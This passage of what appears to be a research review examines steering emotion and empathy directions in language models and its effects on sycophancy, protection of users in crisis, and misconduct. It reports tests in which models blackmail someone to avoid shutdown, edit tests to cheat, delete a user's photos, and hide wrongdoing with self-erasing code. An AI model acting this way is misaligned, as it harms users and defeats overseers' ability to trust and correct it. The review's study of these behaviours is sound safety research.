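Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses to five such scenarios. In each pair, one response put human wellbeing first and the other put the task first. Cadile used 35 pairs to find an empathy direction in each of three small models and the other 15 to test it. At the best layer, the direction's AUROC was 0.996 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen empathic response ranks above a randomly chosen task-focused one.

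The test was easier than that score suggests. The test pairs came from the same scenarios and the same two writers as the training pairs, and Cadile seems to have chosen the best layers using results on the test pairs. About one random direction in twenty scored above 0.857, so the two sets of responses must have differed in many ways. The direction also may not represent empathy. When Cadile applied it to 12 further responses, all of them scored below zero, though the empathic ones were less negative. Cadile suggests that the direction measures a lack of focus on the task.

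Cadile then added and subtracted the direction while the models responded to three of the scenarios. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the harassment but chose to keep collecting coins when the direction was subtracted, and wrote that it would step in to support the victim when it was added. The average success rate was 65.3% for Qwen and 61.7% for Phi-3-mini.

Cadile tried eight nonzero steering strengths on Qwen and ten on Phi-3, and the success rates for individual scenarios are all multiples of one eighth and one tenth, respectively. A "success" is therefore probably a strength at which the model's score moved in the expected direction. If so, steering that had no real effect would succeed about half the time, and these rates would be less impressive.

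In the scenario about suicide, the success rate was exactly 50% in both models. Cadile sees this as a sign that models resist manipulation when someone's life is at stake. But chance would also produce 50%, and both models already responded with relatively high empathy in this scenario before steering, so adding the direction could hardly raise their scores.

The third model, Dolphin, is a version of Llama without safety training. Adding the empathy direction worked 94.4% of the time, but subtracting it produced empty replies and endlessly repeated words. Such broken text isn't evidence that helping depends on the direction.

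### Removing empathy directions at every layer

*Detection != Reliable Control* (August 2026) is the most direct test of whether models need their empathy directions. It examined two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. "Resonance" means responding to someone with feeling, such as concern. "Recognition" means showing in the reply that one understands what the person is going through, so it also concerns expression, despite its name. The study did not measure whether the models could identify an emotion or whether they protected anyone.

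The directions came from EPITOME, a framework for rating empathy in online peer support. For each one, the study took the difference in the model's average activity between 100 exchanges in which the supporter's reply was rated high and 100 in which it was rated low. It then removed that direction from the output of every layer, at every token, while the model answered new prompts, such as one from a user whose sibling hasn't spoken to them since an argument last year. As a control, the study removed five random directions, one at a time.

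GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 7 for cognitive empathy (understanding) and affective empathy (warmth). The table shows how much removing each direction changed the cognitive rating, compared with removing random directions. The direction in the last row comes from the models' activity while they wrote their own replies, rather than while they read other people's.

| Direction removed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
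|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.03 |
| Resonance | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| Direction from the model's own replies | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

In Llama and Qwen, removing an empathy direction had no more effect than removing a random one. But each comparison used only 15 prompts, so it could detect only changes of about one point or more. The results rule out a large loss of expressed empathy in these two models, but not a moderate one, such as a half-point drop, which readers might well notice.

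The study also does not report testing whether a new probe could still detect empathy after the removal, so the models may have kept much of their information about empathy.

### What changed in Gemma

The study repeated the Recognition test in Gemma with 50 prompts. The drop in the cognitive rating shrank from 0.53 to 0.40 but was clearly larger than chance would produce. The affective rating fell by 0.24.

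Removing the direction also shortened Gemma's replies from about 100 words to 66. GPT-4o tended to rate longer replies higher, by about 0.0067 points per word, so the 34-word reduction would account for about 0.23 of the 0.40-point drop. After a fuller adjustment for length and for differences between prompts, the cognitive drop was 0.13 and no longer statistically significant, and the affective drop was almost exactly zero.

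The better evidence comes from a classifier that rated the same replies from 0 to 2. Its average cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11 without the direction, and the difference was still 0.19 after adjusting for length (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.35). The classifier scores only the first 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so the amount of text it scored was usually similar with and without the direction. In practice it gives replies either 0 or 2, so the fall is equivalent to the share of replies showing understanding dropping from about 16% to 6%. Its affective scores stayed near the maximum.

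So Gemma probably does use something along this direction when it puts its understanding of a user into words, though it can still sound warm without it. It is less clear whether the direction represents empathy. It came from layer 40 of 42, close to the final choice of words, and adding a large amount of it there made the text collapse into repetition. Removing it may have made Gemma elaborate less in general, including on the user's feelings, and removing random directions is a weak control for that possibility.

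A second, similar comparison averaged the five random removals for each prompt and gave a length-adjusted drop of 0.22, which just missed statistical significance. The finding needs replication before researchers rely heavily on it.

### Adding warmth, and measuring understanding

The same study also added the directions. Adding Resonance raised the classifier's affective score by 0.29 in Qwen, which is 26% of the normal difference between Qwen's replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The score rose by 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Twelve random directions of the same size had almost no effect on average in Qwen and Llama. Adding Resonance can therefore make Qwen's replies somewhat warmer, at least by this measure.

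Adding Recognition didn't raise the cognitive score in any model, but the study had no reliable way to measure a small increase. The study tested the classifier on 16 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply described the person's particular experience and the other offered a general acknowledgement. The classifier could not reliably tell them apart. Six volunteers did no better on similar pairs, choosing the reply with more understanding 21 times out of 47. They also failed to pick the warmer reply in pairs that differed in warmth, so their choices can't show whether human readers would notice the change in Qwen.

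Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion a month later in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. They also used EPITOME and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but replaced Gemma with Mistral-7B. They found separate directions for emotional reactions, interpretations of what the person is going through, and questions that invite the person to say more. Adding any of the three at layer 15 raised the matching score in every model.

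The first two correspond roughly to Resonance and Recognition, so the studies are easy to compare. The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 2, changed at the highest strength each study used.

| Direction added | Scored by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | Classifier | +0.11 | +0.29 |
| Emotional reactions | Classifier | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| Recognition | Classifier | −0.11 | −0.13 |
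| Interpretations | Classifier | +1.08 | +0.47 |
| Interpretations | GPT-5-mini | +0.07 | −0.01 |

The two studies agree closely about emotional tone. One calls an increase of this size partial and the other calls it reliable, and both descriptions are fair.

They disagree about understanding, but the large increases that Ha and colleagues found depend on the classifier. When GPT-5-mini scored the same replies, the increases nearly vanished. GPT-5-mini gave the unsteered replies about 1.8 out of 2, which left little room for a rise but plenty for a fall. Yet subtracting the direction lowered its score by only 0.085 in Llama and not at all in Qwen or Mistral. The classifier, by contrast, gave Qwen's unsteered replies just 0.16. Two measures that disagree this much can't both be measuring understanding well, and the steering may mainly have added phrases that raise the classifier's score.

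The three directions weren't independent either. In Llama, adding the question direction raised the question score by 0.57 and lowered the emotional reaction score by 0.23, perhaps because a short reply with more questions has less room for sympathy.

Ha and colleagues tested what can change empathic wording. They did not remove any direction, so they did not test whether the wording depends on one, which is what the null results in Llama and Qwen concern. Another of their findings suggests why the results differ. Giving the models personas such as "empathetic person" and "cynical person" changed their empathy scores considerably, but only about 3% of the resulting change in internal activity, measured by its squared size, lay along the three empathy directions. If models can become colder or kinder almost entirely through changes outside these directions, removing one of them would not necessarily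 stop the models from sounding kind.

Results may also depend on where in the model researchers intervene. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (*From Passive to Persuasive*, 2025) changed activity only at locations they had traced to the behaviour, and report that this worked better than untargeted steering. Removing activity at those locations might reveal a dependence that removing a single direction everywhere missed.

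### Warmth and flattery

The user in the Tylenol example feels great and wants to take more. A model that prioritizes pleasing the user might agree, and a friendly tone would not make that reply safer. Making a model warmer could therefore lead it to protect users less if it also becomes more sycophantic.

Sun and colleagues tested how valence and arousal affect sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. Each question included the user's opinion, and the researchers counted how often the model chose the answer that matched it.

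| Steering | Political Typology | NLP Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 97% |
| Lower valence | 47% | 91% |
| Higher valence | not reported | 85% |
| Lower arousal | 61% | 84% |

Lowering valence had the largest effect, reducing agreement with the user by 31 points on the political questions. This fits the idea that pleasant emotion makes a model agreeable. The results on the NLP Survey, which covers opinions about language technology, do not fit it, because raising valence reduced agreement more than lowering valence did. Llama agreed with the user 97% of the time on this survey before steering, so almost any disturbance could only reduce agreement. However, random directions left agreement roughly unchanged, so valence steering had some effect of its own.

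Changing arousal had more consistent effects. Lowering it reduced agreement on all three of the study's benchmarks, though only from 69% to 65% on the third, a set of philosophical questions. Raising it increased agreement on the political questions to 84%. Lowering arousal also made Llama refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so it may simply make negative answers more likely.

Less agreement with users doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. On a question with two options, a model that guessed at random would match the user's opinion half the time, so Llama's 47% could come from independent thinking or from near-random answers. Matching someone's politics is also very different from telling them that a dangerous plan is fine.

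Anthropic's study of Claude found that strengthening directions for emotions such as happy, loving and calm increased sycophancy, while suppressing those directions reduced sycophancy but made Claude harsher. A harsh reply to a distressed user could be a serious failure, even if everything in it is true.

The trade-off may not hold for every model. An informal experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B used 100 prompts in which users made doubtful claims, including delusional and pseudoscientific ones, and scored agreement and tone separately. Adding a mixture of the "happy", "loving" and "proud" directions made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Subtracting it made Qwen harsher and much less sycophantic, but Gemma did not become harsh at any strength tested. Gemma's text broke down under weaker steering than Qwen's, so the experimenters may not have been able to steer it strongly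 enough to make it harsh.

They also tested a direction for people-pleasing, which raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. After they removed the part it shared with the positive emotions, steering with the remainder no longer raised sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. In Qwen the rate was about 18%, compared with 20% without steering. That difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the result suggests that a warm tone can occur without flattery.

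In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. Their example was a model acting as a therapist, which should be kind to a patient who wants to cheer themselves up with ice cream but shouldn't approve of every plan. They measured how often Llama 2 7B preferred the sycophantic or the warm option of two answers.

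| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Warmth added | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, directions separated first | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Subtracting sycophancy removed more than half of the warm answers, but adding warmth left sycophancy unchanged. The two directions overlap, so subtracting one also subtracts part of the other. Ogasawara and colleagues corrected for this by describing the model's activity in coordinates where each trait has its own axis, so that changing one coordinate doesn't change the other. This recovered some of the warmth, but the model still gave fewer warm answers than before steering. They suspect that some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because warmth and sycophancy are partly the same. Another steering method or a newer model might separate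 them better.

### Protective conduct

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, did measure protection of users. They built directions for bad emotional-support habits, such as minimising distress, encouraging escapism and offering "over-emotional validation without guidance", then added them all at once. The steered models had more than 100 conversations of 20 turns each, over half with users in crisis.

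An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. If the user was suicidal, a reply that showed care but left out safety steps such as a crisis line could score only 3. To score 5, the model had to be compassionate, check for immediate danger, give suitable resources and follow up. Unlike the EPITOME scores, this scale gives lower marks to warm replies that offer no practical help.

Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 4.1 to 3.0 with the milder steering, while its text remained almost as coherent as before (92 out of 100, down from 95). Its rating for validation without guidance rose from 15 to 52 out of 100. Steering made Llama both more effusive and less protective. Qwen3-14B's average score fell further, from 4.6 to as low as 1.8, but its coherence fell from 98 to 63, so some of the drop in score probably reflects damaged text.

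Llama still refused harmful requests even as its care for users weakened. Its share of unsafe replies on a benchmark of such requests fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, so a safety test that measured only refusals would have shown an improvement.

These results don't show that protection depends on emotion. Chia and colleagues built their directions from examples of poor support, so adding them should make support poorer whether or not emotion is involved. They also report no comparison with random directions. The AI judge is another weakness, because *Detection != Reliable Control* cites work in which such judges overrated mental health advice and missed safety problems that licensed experts noticed.

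No published experiment appears to have removed an emotion or empathy direction and then measured whether a model still protects a user in danger. Ha and colleagues could not have measured this even with steering, because they excluded posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Such posts tend to trigger refusals or standard safety messages, which would have obscured the differences in empathic style they wanted to study.

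A removal test could use the conversations from Chia and colleagues and score warmth and safety steps separately. It should also include users like the one who took too much Tylenol. The model may have to recognise a user's despair to know that they are in danger, but when a cheerful user has taken an overdose, the danger comes from the dose. If removing fear and sadness representations weakened protection only for the despairing user, the likely explanation would be that the model had become worse at noticing distress. If the model also stopped warning the cheerful user, while still knowing that the dose was toxic, that would be much better evidence that the protective response itself depends on emotion.

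## Blackmail, cheating and destructive actions under emotion steering

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works inside a simulated company. It learns that it faces shutdown and could prevent this by blackmailing someone with incriminating information. Without steering, it chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross report that in Anthropic's April 2026 study, adding a "desperate" direction and subtracting a "calm" one raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to zero.

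Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, attribute the same rise to desperation alone. If the researchers changed both directions at once, we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise came from adding desperation and how much from removing calm.

The study built 171 directions like these by comparing Claude's activity on stories about each emotion with its activity on stories about the others. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate. Unpleasantness alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of desperation. Happy and sad may both have lowered the rate simply by disrupting Claude's planning, and comparing them with random directions would help test this.

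### Cheating with and without agitated text

A model can cheat on a coding task by making the tests pass without solving the problem. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering Claude towards desperation raised its cheating rate from 5% to 70%.

Peiris points out that the replies in those runs showed no signs of desperation. Subtracting calm also made Claude cheat more, but those replies were plainly agitated. Claude wrote interjections in capitals, interrupted itself with ellipses and said outright that it intended to cheat.

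This is the study's most important finding for harm avoidance because it shows that a model's conduct can change without a matching change in tone. Someone reading the replies for signs of distress would have noticed the runs steered away from calm but missed the runs steered toward desperation. The finding also limits the word-based explanation of how steering changes refusal, since desperate words can't have led Claude to cheat in replies that contained none.

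Desperation could have caused the cheating without making the text look desperate. Peiris argues that more desperation should have shown in the text if it were the cause, but a person who is desperate for money can write a calm fraudulent invoice, and Claude's training may keep its writing composed during technical work whatever else is affecting its choices.

An experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* shows more directly that an emotion-related state can affect a choice without appearing in the text. Without steering, models wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had each model process its finished text again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

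The text was identical in every condition, but the model favoured the steered zone more when the steering had been more pleasant. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models tested. Models store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and only those stored results could have carried the steering's effect to the later choice. The same mechanism could influence a harmful choice, although this experiment tested only a harmless one.

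### Pleasant emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic also applied emotion steering to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described the results in the model's system card, which reports its tests. Peiris compares two of the findings. In the first, adding pleasant emotions made the model take more destructive actions during agentic tasks, and adding unpleasant ones made it take fewer. Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern.

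Anthropic's explanation is that unpleasant emotions make the model stop and think. However, a direction for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same effect as one for the emotion "paranoia". The protection against destructive actions may therefore come from caution, which doesn't have to be unpleasant.

When the model kept failing at a task, activity along the desperation direction rose, then dropped once the model found a solution, even if the solution was a cheat. In one case, Mythos Preview had to prove something that could not be proved. Desperation activity rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, setting the free variables to zero. Desperation activity rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick, and then activity for "hopeful" and "satisfied" increased as the model presented an incorrect proof.

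The evidence for the first finding is stronger, because the researchers changed the emotions and measured what the model did. In Mythos Preview, they observed only that desperation came before cheating. Both could result from running out of options, as Peiris suggests. The evidence that adding desperation increases cheating comes from Sonnet 4.5.

### Why "less emotion" has no single effect

Different unpleasant states can also have very different effects on the same choice. In *The Pain Axis*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to stop it from answering every question about its own state with a denial. The model then had to press either a button that permanently deleted the user's poems and photos of their children or one that did nothing.

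| Model | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desperation added, calm subtracted | Blackmail rose from 22% to 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Happy or sad added | Blackmail fell |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calm subtracted | Cheating rose |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Pleasant emotions added | Destructive actions rose |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unpleasant emotions added | Destructive actions fell |
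| Qwen2.5-32B | Pain added | Deleting the photos rose from 0% to 75% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sadness added | Deleting the photos rose from 0% to 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fear added | Deleting the photos rose from 0% to 3% |

Steering Qwen in random directions made it delete the photos 13% of the time, so fear had less effect than random steering. Sadness had a large effect only in some comparisons. When the other button turned on a desk lamp instead of doing nothing, the model deleted the photos 10% of the time under sadness steering, compared with 83% under pain steering.

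The researchers asked Qwen, under pain steering, which button would be "better" to press and which would be "worse". On 52% of prompts, its answer to both questions was the harmful button, so the steering did not simply give it a preference for harm.

If a developer could remove every emotion-related pattern from a model like Claude, the overall effect would depend on which patterns were active in a given task and which kind of misconduct was possible. Removing desperation might reduce cheating on tasks that were going badly, but the model might also do more damage on tasks that were going well, because it would lack the unpleasant states that make it pause. Removing calm could increase cheating, while removing warm emotions could reduce sycophancy.

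Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Some emotional states made the model safer, but the effects were non-monotonic, meaning that a small shift along one dimension and a larger one in the same direction could change behaviour in opposite ways.

### The blackmail test in Gemma 4

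*Gemotions*, an independent project, repeated Anthropic's procedure on Google's open model Gemma4-31B. It generated 171,000 stories for the same 171 emotions, then ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each of four conditions.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Calm added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| Calm subtracted | 91% |

The blackmail rates fall in the same order as for Claude, but the differences between them are too small to support the project's conclusion that emotion directions influence the model's behaviour. With 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two rates is about nine percentage points. Adding desperation raised blackmail by only three points, and even the nine-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is just short of statistical significance.

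Without steering, Gemma chose blackmail in 86% of runs, so the rate could rise by at most 14 points. It had much more room to fall, but adding calm lowered it by only four points. In Claude, steering towards calm and away from desperation eliminated blackmail.

The project tested only one steering strength, which may have been too weak for this model. It also used a compressed version of Gemma, with each weight stored in four bits so that the model would fit on a consumer graphics card. The result doesn't establish whether steering has an effect in Gemma.

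### Subtracting desperation

Most of these experiments added emotion. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, also subtracted desperation to see whether models would cheat less. They used coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so no honest solution can pass. The model should report the contradiction, but Qwen3.6-27B edited the tests in 97% of its runs on one task, despite instructions not to.

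The researchers also built a direction for "task badness", meaning a task going badly. They had the model write stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup, in which the work went either well or badly. The stories could not mention feelings or cheating. Even so, about a third of the direction, by squared length, lay within the space spanned by 53 emotion directions. It was closest to "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated".

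The table shows how often Qwen cheated after the researchers subtracted each direction at the same strength.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Task badness, non-emotional part | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part | 33% |

This is good evidence that shifting emotion-related activity can reduce cheating in Qwen. The random direction had no effect, and the emotional part of task badness reduced cheating far more than the non-emotional part. Desperation alone had a more modest effect. Subtracting it lowered cheating by 33 points, but subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to a failing task, lowered it by 14, so fewer than 20 of the 33 points are specific to desperation.

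Subtracting a direction at this strength changes the model's activity much more than ablating it would. Just before Qwen cheated, activity along the task-badness direction averaged about 6% of the length of the residual stream. Ablation would have removed that 6%. The researchers subtracted 25%, which would leave about −19%, far below anything they observed in ordinary runs. When they subtracted half as much, which is still about twice what ablation would remove, Qwen cheated in 83% of runs. If activity on this task was near the average, ablating the direction at the same layer would probably have reduced cheating only slightly.

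Doubling the strength eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs Qwen repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even just after receiving a message that it had failed. If it believed it had succeeded, it had no reason to cheat. It still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts, so a standard test of ability could have missed the problem. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report that strong steering against desperation also interfered with noticing failure, and an experiment that counted only cheating would have rated these models as the safest.

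The other two models gave weaker results. Subtracting desperation from Gemma-4-31B on a contradictory coding task had no effect at the lower strength. At the higher strength, cheating fell from 42% to 28%. With only 44 to 60 runs per condition, however, a 14-point difference could easily be due to chance.

In a second test, Gemma wrote reports for a client and could copy a competitor's work. It cheated in 35 of 100 runs without steering and 37 of 100 with desperation subtracted. The instructions did not clearly forbid opening the competitor's file, so Gemma may not have treated this as cheating.

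Results from GPT-OSS-20B show why researchers need several random controls. In 18.7% of runs on a programming problem, the model called a forbidden function that supplied the answer. Subtracting the desperation direction lowered this rate to 10.9%, and subtracting the task-badness direction more strongly lowered it to 4%. One of two random directions lowered it to 0.7% (1 run in 146), apparently by making the model reason for longer and solve the problem honestly. The other had no effect.

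### Predicting cheating without controlling it

Activity along an emotion direction can predict misconduct even if steering along that direction has little effect. Jhaveri and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer questions and rejected its answers up to seven times. They then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. Across 72 scenarios with three runs each, the misconduct rate was 65% after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies.

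An increase of one standard deviation in Gemma's desperation reading just before an opportunity for misconduct was associated with about 31% higher odds of misconduct. But steering Gemma by adding desperation lowered misconduct by 4.0 points, about as much as adding a random direction did (4.2 points). The steering was weak, so stronger steering might have had an effect.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, describes a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B. The forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, and it deserves more caution than the other studies here. The model was an ordinary assistant that had not been trained to cheat. It had failed a coding task seven times, faced shutdown if it failed again, and could fake a pass by changing a setting.

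Without steering, Gemma cheated in 26% of 50 responses. Adding a mixture of "calm" and "confident" raised this to 44%, and subtracting the mixture lowered it to 4%. In another version, where the shortcut was a file of saved answers, adding the mixture had the opposite effect, lowering cheating from 46% to 8%.

The study then trained a probe to predict cheating from the model's activity while it wrote its replies. It subtracted the probe's direction at every token, and two Claude models judged whether the new replies involved cheating.

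| Condition | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting, no emotion added | 80% to 70% | 33% to 33% |
| Changed setting, calm and confident added | 53% to 57% | 57% to 27% |
| Saved answers, calm and confident added | 20% to 27% | 38% to 40% |

The average change was zero in Sonnet's ratings and a drop of nine points in Opus's, with almost all of the drop coming from one condition. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, the study could reliably detect only changes of at least about 20 to 25 points. A second direction, associated in the study with how the model engaged with the task, also did not consistently reduce cheating.

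The two judges often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 on cheating in a sample of 100 responses and 0.38 in the suppression experiment. Sonnet also labeled 26% of unsteered responses as cheating in the main experiment and 80% here, though the scenario should be the same. That gap is larger than any effect in the table.

The study suppressed directions associated with cheating and with engagement. Its null result suggests that a direction can predict cheating without the model relying on it to cheat. Because the study didn't suppress the emotion directions, the result doesn't show that cheating can occur without emotion.

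The study also built a direction unrelated to emotion, using stories about AI agents acting with or without authorisation. Steering with this direction had effects as large as those of emotion steering. In a third version of the task, subtracting it lowered cheating from 65% to 20%, with 100 responses per condition but only one judge. A large change under emotion steering is therefore weak evidence that emotion has a special role in cheating.

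### How a direction can be sufficient but not necessary

Suppose a model cheats whenever the pressures on it add up to more than 5. On a very hard task, repeated failure contributes 4, an easy shortcut contributes 3 and desperation contributes 1. The total is 8, so the model cheats, and it would still cheat if desperation were removed, because the total would be 7.

On an easier task, failure contributes 1, the shortcut contributes 2 and desperation contributes nothing, so the total is 3 and the model stays honest. Adding 4 from desperation raises the total to 7, and the model cheats. Desperation is therefore enough to cause cheating on the easier task, although the model would cheat on the hard one without it. Desperation would be necessary only in borderline cases, such as when it contributes 1 to a total of 5.5.

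Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers one task to another. Adding this direction could make Gemma-3-27B choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. Ablating it left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so the model must have had other ways of choosing.

A direction can also be active without affecting the model's choice. In *The Pain Axis*, activity along the pain direction rose when users insulted the model or denied its personhood. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B the deletion button after 140 of these hostile conversations, without steering, and it never pressed the button in 560 choices. Adding the pain direction had made it press the button 75% of the time.

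As with refusal, a removal test for cheating needs tasks on which the intact model misbehaves only some of the time. On the task where Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs, the other pressures may have been enough to cause cheating by themselves. Researchers should also check that the model can still tell when a test has failed, because a model that can't may look honest.

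## Whether the directions represent emotion, and how far alexithymia is a fair comparison

The "desperate" direction that made Claude cheat more could represent desperation, or just the situation of having few options left.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris develops these possibilities into two hypotheses. The functional-emotion hypothesis is that Claude has internal states that function as emotions. For example, something like desperation would arise when a task looks hopeless and push the model towards extreme measures. The situational hypothesis is that Claude represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and then does what its training text suggests an agent in that situation would do. On this view, the emotion directions capture part of this representation because people describe such situations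 in emotional language.

Readings from the 171 emotion directions can't show which hypothesis is right, because they don't measure anything at right angles to all of those directions. In some cases, however, the hypotheses predict different results.

| Measurement | If emotions drive behaviour | If situations drive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion readings while the model covers up a violation | Still active | Flat or neutral |
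| Features linked to cheating during repeated failure | Rise after desperation | Rise before desperation or alongside it |
| Misconduct under steering towards calm | Falls | May continue in a calmer tone |

The first row covers two episodes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card lists under "Instances of covering up wrongdoing". In one, the model got around a permissions limit with code that then erased itself. In the other, it had access to the correct answer and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious.

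Anthropic analysed both episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into features that people can label. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activity into text. Its output included "escalating excitement" while the model built the workaround, but only strategy while the model hid the evidence. Anthropic did not report emotion readings for either episode. Peiris proposes taking them and suggests that Anthropic may already have the results. No paper appears to have reported them since.

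Even a clear result would show less than Peiris hopes. A person can steal in desperation and then hide the theft calmly, so flat readings during a cover-up would not rule out desperation as a part of cheating. Elevated readings would also be ambiguous, because people often describe the risk of getting caught in fearful language.

Removing the emotion directions would be a more direct test. Cheating should fall if emotions drive it, but much of it should remain if situations do, because the removal would leave the part of the situation's representation that lies outside those directions.

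Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues provide the nearest existing evidence. They found that subtracting the emotional part of the "task badness" direction reduced Qwen's cheating far more than subtracting the non-emotional part. If emotion directions were just a proxy for the situation, the non-emotional part should have mattered at least as much. The result counts against a strong version of the situational hypothesis, although it comes from one model on one task and the subtraction went far past zero.

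Defenders of functional emotions can also reply that the two hypotheses overlap. Psychologists who study appraisal hold that emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation, including whether it matters to them and whether they can control it. Having few options left is close to having little control, so a model that evaluates its situation this way and acts accordingly may be performing part of an emotion's function.

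The "desperate" pattern is also quite general. The Transmitter notes that it accompanied blackmail when someone threatened to restrict Claude's capabilities, a very different situation from a coding test that keeps failing. Human emotions are similarly general, since a frightened person may run, hide or lie.

Peiris objects that the functional-emotion hypothesis is hard to falsify if each kind of misconduct can be matched to a different emotion. That is fair, but an explanation that matches each kind to a different situation is just as hard to falsify.

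Peiris also argues that steering towards calm may change only a model's tone, but reports the supporting example backwards. Desperation steering changed the model's behaviour but not its tone.

### Directions for success and failure

Some directions that resemble emotions come from tasks with no emotional content. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user answers +1 or −1. They compared Qwen3-8B's activity just before and just after a paragraph satisfied the rule.

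The resulting axis also tracked whether things were going well on other tasks. Correct code scored higher than corrupted code. Steering Qwen towards the low end made it doubt and restart its reasoning on mathematics problems, while steering it towards the high end made it persist. An estimate of likely success explains this behaviour, though an observer might call the low end anxiety.

Similar directions affect refusal. Williams describes a study by Han and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen model to move through a maze where some emoji tiles added points and others subtracted them. Adding the direction for landing on a bad tile made models refuse more requests, and adding the direction for a good tile made them comply more. This happened even in models never trained on the maze. The axis between the two directions overlapped only slightly with the pleasantness axis found among emotion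 directions (cosine 0.12).

The increase in refusals when a model is steered towards unpleasant emotion could therefore come from a general signal that things are going badly. Researchers who remove a valence direction should also remove a direction like Han's in a separate test and compare the effects on refusal.

### What an emotion has to do

Goldenberg and Gross describe an emotion as an interpretation of a situation, in light of the individual's concerns, that then reorganises how the individual thinks and acts. When someone becomes afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, their decisions speed up and they prepare to escape. These changes last for a while and fade as the situation resolves. An emotion in this sense doesn't require a body, a facial expression or conscious feeling, and even a group can have one if a shared threat narrows its attention and speeds up its decisions.

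Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets emotional situations with some flexibility, but they are troubled that it has one consistent direction for each emotion. Brain-imaging research has not found a consistent region for each human emotion, and the same emotion produces different patterns across people and occasions. They think a stable fear direction looks more like the learned meaning of the word "fear" than like fear itself.

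However, the consistency may come partly from the method. Averaging over many stories always produces a single direction, even if the model's activity varies widely from one frightening story to the next. Researchers would have to measure that variation before concluding that Claude's representation of fear is more uniform than a person's.

Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotion representations don't reorganise Claude's processing, because every pass through the network has the same structure, and that they change its output only as any other context would. But what the model attends to can vary within that structure. Each layer of a transformer uses the residual stream to determine which earlier tokens to draw on, so a fear direction could in principle shift attention towards threatening words. Researchers could test this by adding the direction and measuring where attention goes.

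Some results look like partial reorganisation. Unpleasant emotions made Mythos Preview deliberate more before acting, and in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* steering still affected choices after it stopped. Neither result shows the coordinated change in attention, speed and motivation that Goldenberg and Gross require.

### The evidence for functional valence

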